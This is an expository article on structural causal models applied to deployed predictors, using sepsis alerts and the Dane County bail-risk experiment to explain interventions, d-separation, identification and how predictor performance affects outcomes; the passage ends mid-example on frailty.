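# Structural causal models of deployed predictive systems

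## Structural causal models: equations, arrows and noise terms

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable in a system as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use these models to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system and left the other parts alone. Some researchers now apply them to machine-learning systems in everyday use, such as the risk scores that judges consult before a trial or the alarms that hospitals run on patient records. The system, its output, the people who respond to it and the eventual outcome each get a variable. Researchers can then ask what would happen if somebody replaced the system or removed it.

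Sepsis alerts are a useful example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters, so many hospitals run software that reads patients' records and warns staff when a patient shows signs of it. Developers usually test such a predictor on past records. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen patient who had sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who did not. A hospital deciding whether to turn on the alert wants to know whether more of its patients will live if it does. A high AUROC does not show this, because the doctors in the past records treated their patients without the alert, and the alert can help only by changing what doctors do.

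A predictor can do harm while staying accurate. *From algorithms to action* (2024), by van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, gives an example from lung cancer. A model uses tumour growth rate to predict survival, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours usually die early. A clinician sees the poor forecast and decides against palliative radiotherapy because the patient has too little time left to benefit. But fast-growing tumours are the most susceptible to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they otherwise would. The model still appears accurate when checked after deployment, because these patients had short survival, as predicted.

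### A sepsis alert in four equations

A small model of the alert needs four variables, each with two values for simplicity. X is whether the patient is severely ill on arrival (the predictor's input), R is whether the alert fires (its output), A is whether staff give antibiotics early, and Y is whether the patient dies.

- X = f_X(ε_X)
- R = f_R(X, ε_R)
- A = f_A(X, R, ε_A)
- Y = f_Y(X, A, ε_Y)

The functions can take any form. Each noise term ε covers everything that influences its variable but has no symbol of its own in the model. For example, ε_R might include whether a blood result reached the record before the software ran, and ε_Y might include the patient's general constitution. The word "noise" is slightly misleading. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that these are real background factors, unlike the residuals of a regression, which are uncorrelated with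 the regressors by definition. For now, we assume that the four noise terms are independent of one another, which means, roughly, that no unlisted factor influences two of the variables.

In a structural equation, the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. Algebra doesn't preserve this direction. If the severity of a symptom is y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease, the equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom produced the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright met this problem in the 1920s and drew arrows alongside his equations to show the direction of causation, in what were later called path diagrams. His equations were linear. The framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in the mid-1990s keeps the arrows, allows nonlinear equations, and adds the potential outcomes (described below) that the statisticians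 Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin had developed for experiments and observational studies.

The causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow into that node from every variable that appears in its equation. Here the arrows are X → R, X → A, X → Y, R → A and A → Y. No path along the arrows returns to its starting node, so this is a directed acyclic graph.

The missing arrows express the model's assumptions, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be tiny. There is no arrow from R to Y, so in this model the alert can affect survival only through early antibiotics. This assumption would be false if, for example, the alert also led nurses to check on the patient more often and the extra visits helped.

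### Seeing an alert and making one fire

The do(·) operator represents an intervention. For example, do(R = 1) replaces the equation for R with R = 1 and leaves the other three equations unchanged. Conditioning on R = 1 instead selects the patients for whom the alert fired under the original equations. Some invented figures for 1,000 patients show how much the results can differ.

| Patients | Alert | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
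|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | fired | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| Severely ill | silent | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Less ill | fired | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Less ill | silent | 720 | 36 | 5% |

Of the 240 patients with an alert, 52 died (21.7 percent), compared with 52 of the 760 without one (6.8 percent). On these figures, the alert appears harmful.

The intervention do(R = 1) makes the alert fire for all 1,000 patients. Of the 200 severely ill patients, 30 percent die, and of the other 800, 5 percent die, for a total of 60 + 40 = 100 deaths, or 10 percent. Under do(R = 0), the alert never fires and there are 80 + 40 = 120 deaths, or 12 percent. Making the alert fire therefore prevents 20 deaths per thousand patients, even though, without intervention, patients with alerts die at about three times the rate of patients without them.

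Both calculations use the same four death rates and differ only in the weights, as the general formulas in *Causal Inference* (2025), by Wang, Richardson and Robins, make plain:

- Seeing: P(Y = 1 | R = r) = Σ_x P(Y = 1 | R = r, X = x) · P(X = x | R = r)
- Doing: P(Y = 1 | do(R = r)) = Σ_x P(Y = 1 | R = r, X = x) · P(X = x)

Two-thirds of patients with an alert are severely ill, compared with a fifth of all patients. This is why the death rate is 21.7 percent after an observed alert but 10 percent after a forced one.

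Calculating the effect of an intervention assumes that the other equations stay the same, a property known as autonomy. Wang and colleagues caution that real systems do not always have it, since an intervention may change how people behave or how they report the outcome. Under do(R = 1), for example, the software would warn staff about every patient, staff would soon stop looking at the alerts, and f_A would change. The same may happen at much lower alert rates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside validation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients and missed 67 percent of those with sepsis, creating a risk of alert fatigue. The 10 percent figure assumes that nurses respond to the thousandth alert as they did to the first.

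### One patient, two outcomes

The equations also define what would have happened to a particular patient. In a causal model a patient amounts to a set of noise values, because ε_X, ε_R, ε_A and ε_Y between them settle everything else. Keep those values, set R to r, and solve the equations again. The result is the potential outcome

Y(r) = f_Y(X, f_A(X, r, ε_A), ε_Y),

which is the value Y would take for the same person if the output were r. Fixing several variables at once works the same way, with each fixed value listed in the brackets. Every patient has both a Y(1) and a Y(0), and the records contain only the one that matches the alert the patient actually had. The notation also carries a quiet assumption, that Y(r) depends on this patient's alert alone. If an alert in one bed pulls a nurse away from the next, that assumption fails.

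Let a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, stand for the combined effect of ε_A and ε_Y on a severely ill patient. Suppose the patient dies if u is below 0.40 without an alert, or below 0.30 with one. A patient with u = 0.35 dies without the alert and lives with it. A patient with u = 0.20 dies either way, and one with u = 0.70 lives either way. The alert would save the one in ten severely ill patients whose u is between 0.30 and 0.40.

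But other equations fit the same death rates. For example, the rule for patients without an alert could stay the same, while patients with an alert die if u is above 0.70. The rates are still 40 and 30 percent, and no trial could distinguish the two sets of equations, because each patient goes through only one condition. Under the new rule, though, the alert saves four severely ill patients in ten and kills three in ten. Average effects are therefore far easier to establish than claims about individuals. Pearl makes the same point with an experiment that has equal death rates in both groups, where the treatment may have done nothing, or may have killed many people and saved as many others.

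### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph with independent noise terms also implies which variables should be statistically independent of each other, and given which others. All of these independences can be worked out from three ways of arranging three variables.

In a chain, such as R → A → Y, the two ends are related, and holding the middle variable fixed cuts the relation. A fork, such as R ← X → Y, relates its two ends through a shared cause, and here too holding the middle variable fixed cuts the relation. (This is the fork that made the alert look deadly.)

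Conditioning on a collider, a variable that two arrows point into, can by contrast make independent causes dependent. Suppose an alert and an unrelated heart-rhythm problem can each send a patient to intensive care. The two are independent across the whole hospital, but not among patients in intensive care. If a patient there never had an alert, something else must have caused the transfer, so the heart problem becomes more likely. Pearl gives the example of two independent coin tosses. If we learn that at least one coin came up tails, then a head on one means the other is tails.

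The d-separation rule combines these. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution that the model can generate. In the sepsis graph, X and A together d-separate R and Y. So among equally ill patients who had the same treatment, the alert should carry no further information about who dies, which a hospital with good records can check. If the alert does carry further information, at least one assumption in the graph is wrong, though the check does not show which.

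The same rule shows which variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of R on Y from records. A set of variables is sufficient if it contains no descendant of R and blocks every path from R to Y that begins with an arrow into R. Pearl named this the back-door criterion. Severity, X, meets it, which is why averaging over severity gave the right answer for the forced alert. Adjusting for treatment, A, would violate the criterion because treatment is a consequence of the alert. Comparing only patients with the same treatment would block the route by which the alert affects Y.

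### Causes and steps that nobody recorded

Records can omit a common cause of R and Y. For example, short-staffed wards may enter vital signs late, so that the alert fires less often, and their patients may also wait longer for everything else. If the records do not include staffing, the convention is to draw a two-headed arrow, R ↔ Y, which corresponds to a correlation between ε_R and ε_Y in the equations. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) gives a practical reason for this shorthand. One could draw any number of hidden variables, but a given set of observed variables has only finitely many graphs with one-headed and two-headed arrows.

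The missing variable may instead lie between two recorded ones. A hospital might log alerts and deaths but keep no usable record of when treatment began. Substituting the equation for A into the one for Y removes A from the model and makes Y a function of X, R and the pair (ε_A, ε_Y). In the graph, the chain R → A → Y becomes a single arrow R → Y. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) proves that removing variables in this way preserves all interventional and counterfactual distributions of the variables that remain.

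*Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) lists the rules for deleting one hidden variable H from a graph:

- V → H → W leaves V → W.
- V ← H → W leaves V ↔ W.
- V ↔ H → W leaves V ↔ W.

If the hospital also records kidney injury, K, and treatment affects both K and death, then deleting treatment from the graph leaves R → Y, R → K and Y ↔ K. An analyst who controls for kidney injury is now conditioning on a collider, which opens a non-causal path between the alert and death. Wang and colleagues use a graph of this shape to warn against adjusting for things that happen after treatment.

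### What the records can settle

Assumptions and data identify a causal quantity when they together determine its value. Under Pearl's formal definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of the observed variables must also give the same value for the quantity.

The sepsis table shows how identification can fail, because it also fits a model that includes the hidden staffing variable and in which the alert has no effect. In that model, severely ill patients die at a rate of 25 percent on well-staffed wards and 50 percent on short-staffed ones. Of the 160 severely ill patients with an alert, 128 were on well-staffed wards, so 32 + 16 = 48 died. Of the 40 without an alert, 16 were on well-staffed wards, so 4 + 12 = 16 died. These totals match the table exactly. The alert prevents 20 deaths per thousand in one model and none in the other, and more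 records of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

Ruling out the hidden common cause does settle the question. In terms of potential outcomes, the assumption is conditional ignorability, which means that, given X, the potential outcomes are independent of whether the alert actually fired. Randomizing the alert would make this true by design. Without randomization, somebody has to argue for it from knowledge of the wards, because the table looks the same whether or not the assumption holds.

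The calculation also requires overlap, which means that each kind of case has some chance of receiving each output being compared. The figure for do(R = 0) used a death rate of 40 percent for severely ill patients without an alert, based on just 40 people. If the alert had fired for all 200 severely ill patients, there would have been no records from which to calculate that rate. Liu and colleagues require the probability of each option to be at least some fixed number above zero for every kind of case that occurs. Software that fires exactly when a score crosses a threshold does not meet this condition.

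### Judging predictors as interventions

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that developers of medical AI should start from the patient outcome they want and work backwards. A system helps patients by changing what clinicians do, and the effect of those changes on outcomes is a causal question that can't be answered by measuring accuracy on held-out records. They still see a use for easier checks such as the silent trial, in which the software runs on live patients but the people treating them don't see its output. One such trial found that a predictor of kidney obstruction in infants had deteriorated, partly because the new patients differed in age. However, a silent trial cannot measure benefit to patients, because output that clinicians don't see cannot change A.

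Liu and colleagues make the same case for courts, schools and welfare offices, and want the standard problem to include decisions and outcomes along with the prediction. In one of their examples, a tool suggested labour-market programmes for jobseekers. A large pilot study randomized which caseworkers had access to it, and they largely ignored it. In the notation above, f_A hardly depended on R, so it made little difference how good R was.

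Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) reported a large test of this kind for a sepsis alert, the SCREEN trial, in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. The same alert ran on wards in five Saudi hospitals, silently at first, and a randomized schedule set when each ward's staff would begin to see it. The alert was a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning, but the design would suit any predictor. Staff responded to the visible alert. According to Critical Care Reviews' appraisal, 14.4 percent of patients who triggered a visible alert had intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8 percent of those who triggered a silent one.

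The effect on deaths is harder to interpret. The raw death rates were nearly the same, at 3.2 percent with visible alerts and 3.1 percent with silent ones. After adjustment for ward and calendar period, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with visible alerts (confidence interval 7 to 23 percent). The trial ran through the Covid pandemic, and 11.8 percent of patients in the visible-alert group arrived with Covid, against 5.2 percent in the silent-alert group. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the benefit appears only after it, and *C. difficile* infections and emergency calls for cardiac arrest increased. The trial is decent evidence that showing the alert saved lives on those wards, but much weaker evidence than its 60,055 admissions might suggest.

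Trials like this are slow and expensive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that when a trial is cheap, developers may as well build an ordinary predictor and test it in the trial. When a trial is costly, impractical or unethical, they prefer models that predict what would happen under each treatment, which require causal assumptions as well as data. They also point out that a new predictor has no column in the historical data, unlike the treatment, outcome and patient characteristics in the usual confounding problem, because nobody was using it when those patients were treated. Deploying the predictor changes how doctors decide, so a causal model used to study it must include a separate variable for it.

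## How a deployed predictor, its performance and its outcomes become variables

Developers retrain medical software much more often than hospitals can test it. Suppose several hospitals run a randomized trial of a sepsis alert, and a year later the developer retrains the predictor on newer records. The trial measured the effect of the old version, and nobody wants to wait for another. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out what we can infer about the new version from the old trial. Its causal model has one variable for the predictor and another for the predictor's performance.

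They have in mind a cluster trial, in which chance assigns whole hospitals to an arm instead of single patients. One arm might have no alert, while each of the others runs a different predictor. The model has six equations:

- D = f_D(ε_D)
- Π = f_Π(D)
- X = f_X(ε_X)
- R = Π(X)
- M = f_M(Π)
- Y = f_Y(R, X, M, ε_Y)

Chen and Oberst assume that the three noise terms are mutually independent. Randomization makes ε_D independent of the other two, but the independence of those two from each other has to be justified by argument.

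### From the trial arm to the patient

D is the hospital's trial arm. No arrow points into D because the arm is assigned at random, and its noise term ε_D is the coin toss or the computer's random number. If hospitals chose their own arm, those with sicker patients might be more likely to choose the alert, and the graph would need a common cause of D and X.

Π is the predictor that the hospital runs. Its equation has no noise term because the arm fully determines the predictor, so every hospital in arm 2 runs π_2. Each value of Π is a whole rule for turning records into outputs, which is unusual but causes no problems. The equation would be wrong if some hospitals in arm 2 switched the software off or adjusted its threshold.

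X is the patient data the predictor takes as input, such as breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. The graph has no arrow from Π to X, which means assuming that the predictor does not change its own inputs. This is reasonable for readings taken before the software first runs, but less so for later ones, such as results from blood drawn in the afternoon because of a morning alert.

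R is the predictor's output, which here is whether the alert fires. It has no noise term either, because the same software always gives the same output for the same record. Chen and Oberst define X as the predictor's actual input, so a late blood result, which the four-equation model included in ε_R, is now a difference in X.

M is the predictor's performance, a single number such as its accuracy or its precision (the share of its alerts that are correct). Developers can calculate it on past records. M has no noise term, and its only incoming arrow is from Π, so a predictor has the same M in every hospital and for every patient. The label used to calculate M can differ from the outcome of interest, Y. In Chen and Oberst's example, M measures how well the alert predicts disease onset within the next hour, while Y is whether the patient survives.

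Y has arrows from R, X and M, plus a noise term ε_Y for everything else. The outcome is survival, so Y = 1 now means that the patient lives. The human action A is no longer a variable, just as treatment was left out earlier when a hospital kept no record of it. So f_Y covers both how staff respond to an alert and how their treatment affects the patient, and ε_Y includes factors such as whether the nurse on duty was busy.

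Two absent arrows do most of the work. Neither D nor Π points directly to Y, so a predictor can affect a patient only through its output for that patient and through its performance. This is why a potential outcome needs just two arguments, Y(r, m). For a new predictor π_e, the quantity that the hospital wants is

E[Y(π_e)] = E[Y(π_e(X), f_M(π_e))].

A developer can find both arguments on the right without deploying π_e, by running it on the trial's patient records and measuring its performance. The developer still has to learn how patients do under each combination of output and performance, and the old trial may have data on that. If there were an arrow from Π to Y, the potential outcome would have the predictor itself as a third argument, and no old trial would include patients for whom that argument was π_e.

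### Why performance is a cause of outcomes

A patient's survival can depend on the software's performance because performance affects whether staff trust its alerts. Staff tend to act on alerts they have found reliable, but tend not to after a string of false alarms. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) cites research showing that people's trust in a system's recommendations depends on both the system's stated accuracy and the accuracy they have observed.

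Chen and Oberst also argue for the arrow from M to Y by showing that omitting it implies an absurd trial design. If M had no effect on Y, the best possible trial would have an alert that fires for every patient in one arm and no alert in the other. Every kind of patient would then appear both with and without an alert, and researchers could evaluate any future predictor by combining the two arms. They would use survival from the always-alert arm for patients the new predictor would flag, and survival from the no-alert arm for the rest.

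But staff in the always-alert arm would soon stop responding, as they would under do(R = 1). Among the severely ill patients in the earlier table, the death rate with an alert might then rise from 30 to 40 percent, the same as without one. Anyone combining the two arms would conclude that no sepsis alert can save anyone, even one that fires rarely and is usually right.

The arrow from M to Y in the graph shows what went wrong. The always-alert arm contains data on Y(1, m) only for a very low m, while a good predictor has a high m.

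This is a good argument that something besides the patient's own alert matters, but a weaker one that this other factor is accuracy. An alert that fires for everyone is both inaccurate and incessant, and a nurse could stop responding for either reason.

### The same alert from two predictors

Performance can vary while the output for a given patient stays the same, because two predictors can agree about that patient and disagree about others. In a hypothetical example, two predictors use the same risk score, from 0 to 10, and differ only in their threshold.

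| | Fires above | Alerts per 1,000 patients | Correct alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_1 | 7 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| π_2 | 4 | 300 | 75 | 25% |

A patient with a score of 8 gets an alert from either predictor, so R = 1 under both. But a hospital running π_2 gets three times as many other alerts, most of them false, so the patient's two potential outcomes, Y(1, 0.50) and Y(1, 0.25), may well differ.

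The difference is due entirely to other patients, those with scores between 4 and 7. The notation Y(r) ruled out such influence between patients, but Chen and Oberst allow it as long as all of it passes through M. A cluster trial suits this assumption because a nurse whose hospital is in one arm forms an opinion of only one predictor. If patients were randomized individually, the same nurse would learn about several predictors at once.

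In a computer simulation by Chen and Oberst, the probability of survival in one group of patients is 0.4 + 0.5r + 0.1rm, where r is 1 with an alert and 0 without one, and m is the predictor's accuracy. Without an alert, 40 percent of these patients survive. With an alert, 94 percent survive if the predictor is 40 percent accurate, and 96 percent survive if it is 60 percent accurate. Chen and Oberst chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real equivalents.

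M drops out of the rule when r = 0 because Chen and Oberst treat silence as a neutral output, after which staff behave as though there were no software. This also solves a problem in the control arm, where M would otherwise be undefined because software that never fires has no alerts from which to calculate a precision. However, silence may not always be neutral, since a nurse who trusts the alert might take the lack of one as a sign that a patient is fine and check on them less often.

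### Adding the true label

In 2026, Chen and Oberst published a revised model with Zhang and Skalnes in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*. The new model adds the true label Z, which in the sepsis example is whether the patient really has sepsis, and lets performance differ between kinds of patient.

| Variable | Chen and Oberst | Zhang and colleagues |
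|---|---|---|
| Arm | D = f_D(ε_D) | D = f_D(ε_D) |
| Predictor | Π = f_Π(D) | Π = f_Π(D) |
| Inputs and true label | X = f_X(ε_X) | (X, Z) = f_XZ(ε_XZ) |
| Output | R = Π(X) | R = Π(X) |
| Performance | M = f_M(Π) | M = f_M(X, Π) |
| Outcome | Y = f_Y(R, X, M, ε_Y) | Y = f_Y(R, X, Z, M, ε_Y) |

X and Z share a noise term, so the equations don't specify how the two are causally related. Sepsis may cause the fast breathing that the predictor takes as input, old age may raise the risk of sepsis, or some unrecorded illness may cause both X and Z.

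The new arrow from Z to Y allows an alert to have one effect when it is right and another when it is wrong. In the 2025 model, whether the patient had sepsis was part of the noise term ε_Y. Staff who trust a predictor follow it when it is right, which helps patients, but also when it is wrong. A false alert from a respected system is more likely to get a patient unneeded antibiotics than one from a system that everyone ignores. Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that higher performance improves outcomes after a correct prediction and worsens them after an incorrect one. Chen and Oberst had assumed that, for a given output, better performance never does harm. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom made that earlier assumption, now think it probably fails outside a narrow range of settings.

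The change to M also accounts for differences in trust. People who work with a predictor learn where it does well and where it doesn't. Staff might find that a sepsis alert is reliable for surgical patients but useless for dialysis patients, whose blood results are always abnormal, and so respond differently to the same alert in the two groups. Under M = f_M(X, Π), performance varies between patients in one hospital, so the graph gains an arrow from X to M. Researchers must then estimate performance separately for each kind of patient, often from few cases.

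Zhang and colleagues place the human action A between the output and the outcome in their full graph, but do not require anyone to record it. In their main example, a radiologist sees a suggested diagnosis for a chest X-ray and then writes a report. The action is the wording of the report, which would be very hard to code as a variable. They remove A using the usual rules for hidden variables to get the equations in the table.

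They also assume that R has no effect on Z. This is sensible if the label is whether the patient has pneumonia when the software runs, and somebody can establish that later. It fails if the label is "develops sepsis within twelve hours" and the alert leads to antibiotics that prevent sepsis. This is one way deployment can change the labels used to judge a predictor.

Other researchers leave M out. Zhang and colleagues describe a trial design by Nercessian and colleagues (2025) that assumes a patient has the same outcome under any two predictors that make the same prediction for that patient. With that assumption, a new version needs fresh data only for the patients on whom it disagrees with the old one. But in the example with two thresholds, the assumption would mean that the patient with a score of 8 does equally well in both hospitals.

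### What else about a predictor could matter

Chen and Oberst explicitly assume that R and M capture a predictor's whole effect on outcomes, though the predictor could plausibly affect outcomes in other ways.

If M is precision, two predictors can have the same M while one fires five alerts per shift and the other twenty. Raji and Liu model a decision-maker with limited capacity, who becomes less likely to follow recommendations as the share of cases flagged as high-risk rises, whether or not the flags are correct. Staff would therefore respond differently to the two predictors.

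Experience is another. Raji and Liu have a separate model for loss of trust, in which the probability of following the next recommendation is

J_{i+1} = b − f(w_i),

where b is the person's starting level, w_i is the share of the first i cases in which they saw a recommendation that proved wrong, and f is larger for larger shares. This quantity belongs to a person at a certain moment. A nurse on her first day has seen no errors, and her colleague may have had an unlucky month. The equation M = f_M(Π) gives both of them the same value because they use the same software.

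How staff respond also depends on how the software presents its output. A warning that blocks the screen is harder to overlook than a coloured dot, and an alert that lists the abnormal readings gives the nurse more information than a bare alarm. Novelty may matter too, if staff pay attention to a new tool for a few weeks and then stop.

Researchers can deal with some of these routes inside the model. They can treat an explanation as part of the output, so that R becomes "alert, because of low blood pressure", although predictors will then give identical outputs less often. They can use the same display in every arm and for the new predictor. They can also build the alert rate into M, but Chen and Oberst need M to be a single number that runs from worse to better, and there is no obvious way to rank a precise predictor that fires constantly against a less precise one that fires rarely. Novelty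 is harder to handle because it depends on the date, not on the predictor.

An ordinary trial cannot be used to test whether R and M are enough. In a trial with one predictor and a control arm, every alert comes with the same M. If there are two predictors and the more accurate one does better on patients for whom both fire, the reason could be its accuracy, its display or any other difference between them. As long as each predictor has its own value of M, that value simply identifies the predictor. Because f_Y can take any form, some version of it will fit whatever differences appear between the arms. The fitted function may be unreliable for predicting the effect of π_e, which may have an accuracy between the two and a display unlike either.

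The claim can be tested when two arms have the same M. It then implies that patients with the same X and the same output have the same survival rate in both arms. Suppose that two predictors both have a precision of 40 percent, and that both would fire for 2,000 of the patients in each arm. If 80 percent of these patients survive in one arm and 74 percent in the other, and the trial has enough hospitals to rule out chance, then R and M do not account for the whole effect. The cleanest test uses the same predictor in both arms with different displays. R and M are then equal by construction for every patient, so a difference in survival would mean that the graph is missing an arrow from D to Y. Finding no difference would support the claim only for the displays or predictors that the trial compared.

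Chen and Oberst recommend trials with several predictors, partly so that researchers can check assumptions on patients for whom the outputs agree. But the checks they propose compare predictors with different performance. If a better predictor led to worse outcomes, that would contradict their assumption about the direction of M's effect, but the checks can't establish that something other than M was responsible.

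The simulations in the two papers don't help here either. Zhang and colleagues simulate judges who receive an alert about high-risk defendants. A judge who would require bail 30 percent of the time without an alert does so about 39 percent of the time after an alert with a precision of 0.4, and about 49 percent if the precision is 0.8. The researchers wrote the simulation so that the alert and its precision are the only things about the predictor that affect the judge.

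### The Dane County bail experiment

Those simulated judges are based on data from a real court, where researchers recorded the human action and made their main assumption about a different arrow. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). At the first hearing after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or to demand cash bail. The PSA scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. According to the 2020 account, it uses nine factors from the person's criminal history, plus age. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

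Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history only if the case number ended in an even digit. Clerks assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not manipulate them, so who got a printout was effectively random. Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use the first year's cases, one per person, for a total of 1,891.

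In the notation of the sepsis example, D is whether the judge gets the printout, R is the recommendation, A is the judge's decision, and Y is whether the person commits a new crime, so Y = 1 is the bad outcome. The printout had almost no overall effect. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 with it. New crimes followed in 28.0 percent of cases without the printout and 27.3 percent with it, and missed court dates in 29.3 percent without it and 29.7 percent with it. There were hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards risky men, but only 400 of the cases involved women.

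The printout did influence the judge somewhat. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0). The counts in their 2024 preprint show where the change came from.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail without printout | Cash bail with printout |
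|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The judge demanded cash bail about as often as before, but from a slightly different set of people. Even with the printout, the judge gave a signature bond in nearly half of the cases where the PSA recommended cash bail.

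It is hard to tell whether these decisions were better. A judge can err by releasing somebody who then commits a crime, or by requiring bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only the first kind of error appears in the records, because nobody knows what a person who had to post bail would have done on a signature bond.

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the printout can affect a person's later behaviour only through the judge's decision, so D → A → Y is the only route from D to Y in the graph. The share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond is then the same in both arms, apart from chance. Those who get a signature bond can be identified from the records, but the rest, who face unnecessary cash bail, can't. Since the two groups add up to the same share in each arm, if one group is larger in one arm, the other must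 be smaller there by the same amount.

In Imai and colleagues' data, for example, releases on a signature bond with no new crime made up 494 of 943 cases without the printout (52.4 percent) and 503 of 948 with it (53.1 percent), so unnecessary bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. Releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. In total, the judge's mistakes fell by a little under two points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjust for the characteristics of each case, also find no significant improvement. They report that following the PSA without a judge would have led to more unnecessary bail, and that the judge alone is preferable if one unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a crime. They present these results as an illustration of their method because the analysis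 covers only around 40 percent of the cases in the experiment.

The assumption could fail if the judge told people what the PSA recommended and this changed how they behaved. A more likely problem, raised by Imai and colleagues, is that the printout may also affect other conditions the judge imposes, such as monitoring. Their variable A records only the bail decision, so any effect of the printout through monitoring would not pass through A.

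Chen and Oberst's model avoids this problem because it places no restriction on what happens between the output and the outcome. The function f_Y covers any response the judge makes to the PSA, whether bail, monitoring or something else. However, Chen and Oberst must assume that R and M are all that matters about a predictor. The Dane County analysis doesn't need this assumption because it compares one predictor with none. Ben-Michael and colleagues can bound how well any new rule would do if it replaced the judge. They tried this with Llama 3, an older language model, and found that it was also harsher than the judge. But they can't tell how the judge would have decided if given a different score, because that depends on how people respond to a predictor they have never used. Chen and Oberst introduced M to describe that response.

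Both published analyses of the Dane County data assume that a printout in one case has no effect on the judge's decision in another. To make this more plausible, they use only each person's first arrest, and they cite evidence consistent with it. Raji and Liu are not convinced, because the same judge decided all the cases. Even with repeat arrests left out, a judge who sees the PSA for only half of all cases may want to be consistent, and so ignore it in every case or start guessing what it would have recommended in the others.

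In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows recommendations only if they have come with more than a certain share of the cases so far. If the threshold is 60 percent, a judge who gets the PSA printout in half of all cases will ignore it after the first few. The experiment would then find almost no effect, even though a court that provided the printout in every case would see a large one. Raji and Liu point to designs from economics that first randomize the share of people in each group who receive a treatment, and then randomize who receives it. Under such a design, some judges would see the PSA in a quarter of their cases and others in nearly all of them, whereas the Dane County study had one judge, who saw it in half.

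## What it means to assume independent noise terms

In their model of a cluster trial, Chen and Oberst assume that the noise terms ε_D, ε_X and ε_Y are mutually independent, so knowing any two of them gives no information about the third. This means that nothing outside the model influences more than one of the trial arm, the patient data and the outcome. A factor that affects only one of these can stay in the noise. For example, an undiagnosed allergy to an antibiotic may affect a patient's survival without affecting the breathing rate on arrival or the hospital's arm, so it belongs in ε_Y. An omitted common cause violates the assumption, but whether that matters depends on which variables it connects and what is being estimated.

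### From independent noise to conditional ignorability

Researchers observe the potential outcome Y(1, 0.50) only for patients who had a sepsis alert at a hospital whose predictor has a precision of 50 percent. To infer it for other patients, they need the patients who had such an alert to be typical of all patients with the same X. This condition is called conditional ignorability, and it means that Y(r, m) is independent of (R, M) given X. It follows from the noise assumption in a few steps, the first of which is to consider only the patients with X = x.

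1. The arm determines the predictor, which determines M and, for a fixed x, also determines R. Among these patients, R and M therefore vary only because ε_D varies.
2. The potential outcome is Y(r, m) = f_Y(r, x, m, ε_Y). Since r, x and m are fixed, it varies only because ε_Y varies.
3. ε_D is independent of the pair (ε_X, ε_Y), and X is a function of ε_X. So ε_D is independent of the pair (X, ε_Y), which implies that ε_D and ε_Y are independent among patients with X = x.
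4. (R, M) is a function of ε_D, and Y(r, m) is a function of ε_Y, so the two are independent among these patients.

Researchers can then replace the potential outcome with the recorded one:

E[Y(r, m) | X = x] = E[Y | R = r, M = m, X = x].

The right side is an average over trial records, provided the trial includes such patients.

Only step 3 uses independence. Randomization makes ε_D independent of everything about the patients, including how their vital signs relate to their chances of survival. It can't make ε_X and ε_Y independent of each other, but this estimate doesn't require that.

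Step 3 requires ε_D to be independent of the pair (ε_X, ε_Y), which is stronger than being independent of each separately. Suppose ε_X and ε_Y are two fair coins and ε_D records whether they match. ε_D alone gives no information about either coin, but if we know the first coin from X, we can work out the second from ε_D. Randomization also rules out this kind of dependence.

### A hidden cause of vital signs and survival

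Frailty is an example of a hidden cause that does no harm here. Suppose a trial has two arms of 1,000 patients, with 200 frail patients in each, and the records include breathing rate but not frailty. In each arm, 160 of the frail patients breathe fast, as do 160 of the other 800. One arm has an alert that fires for everyone who breathes fast, and the other has no alert. Without an alert, 60 percent of frail patients and 90 percent of the others survive. The alert raises survival by five percentage points in both groups.

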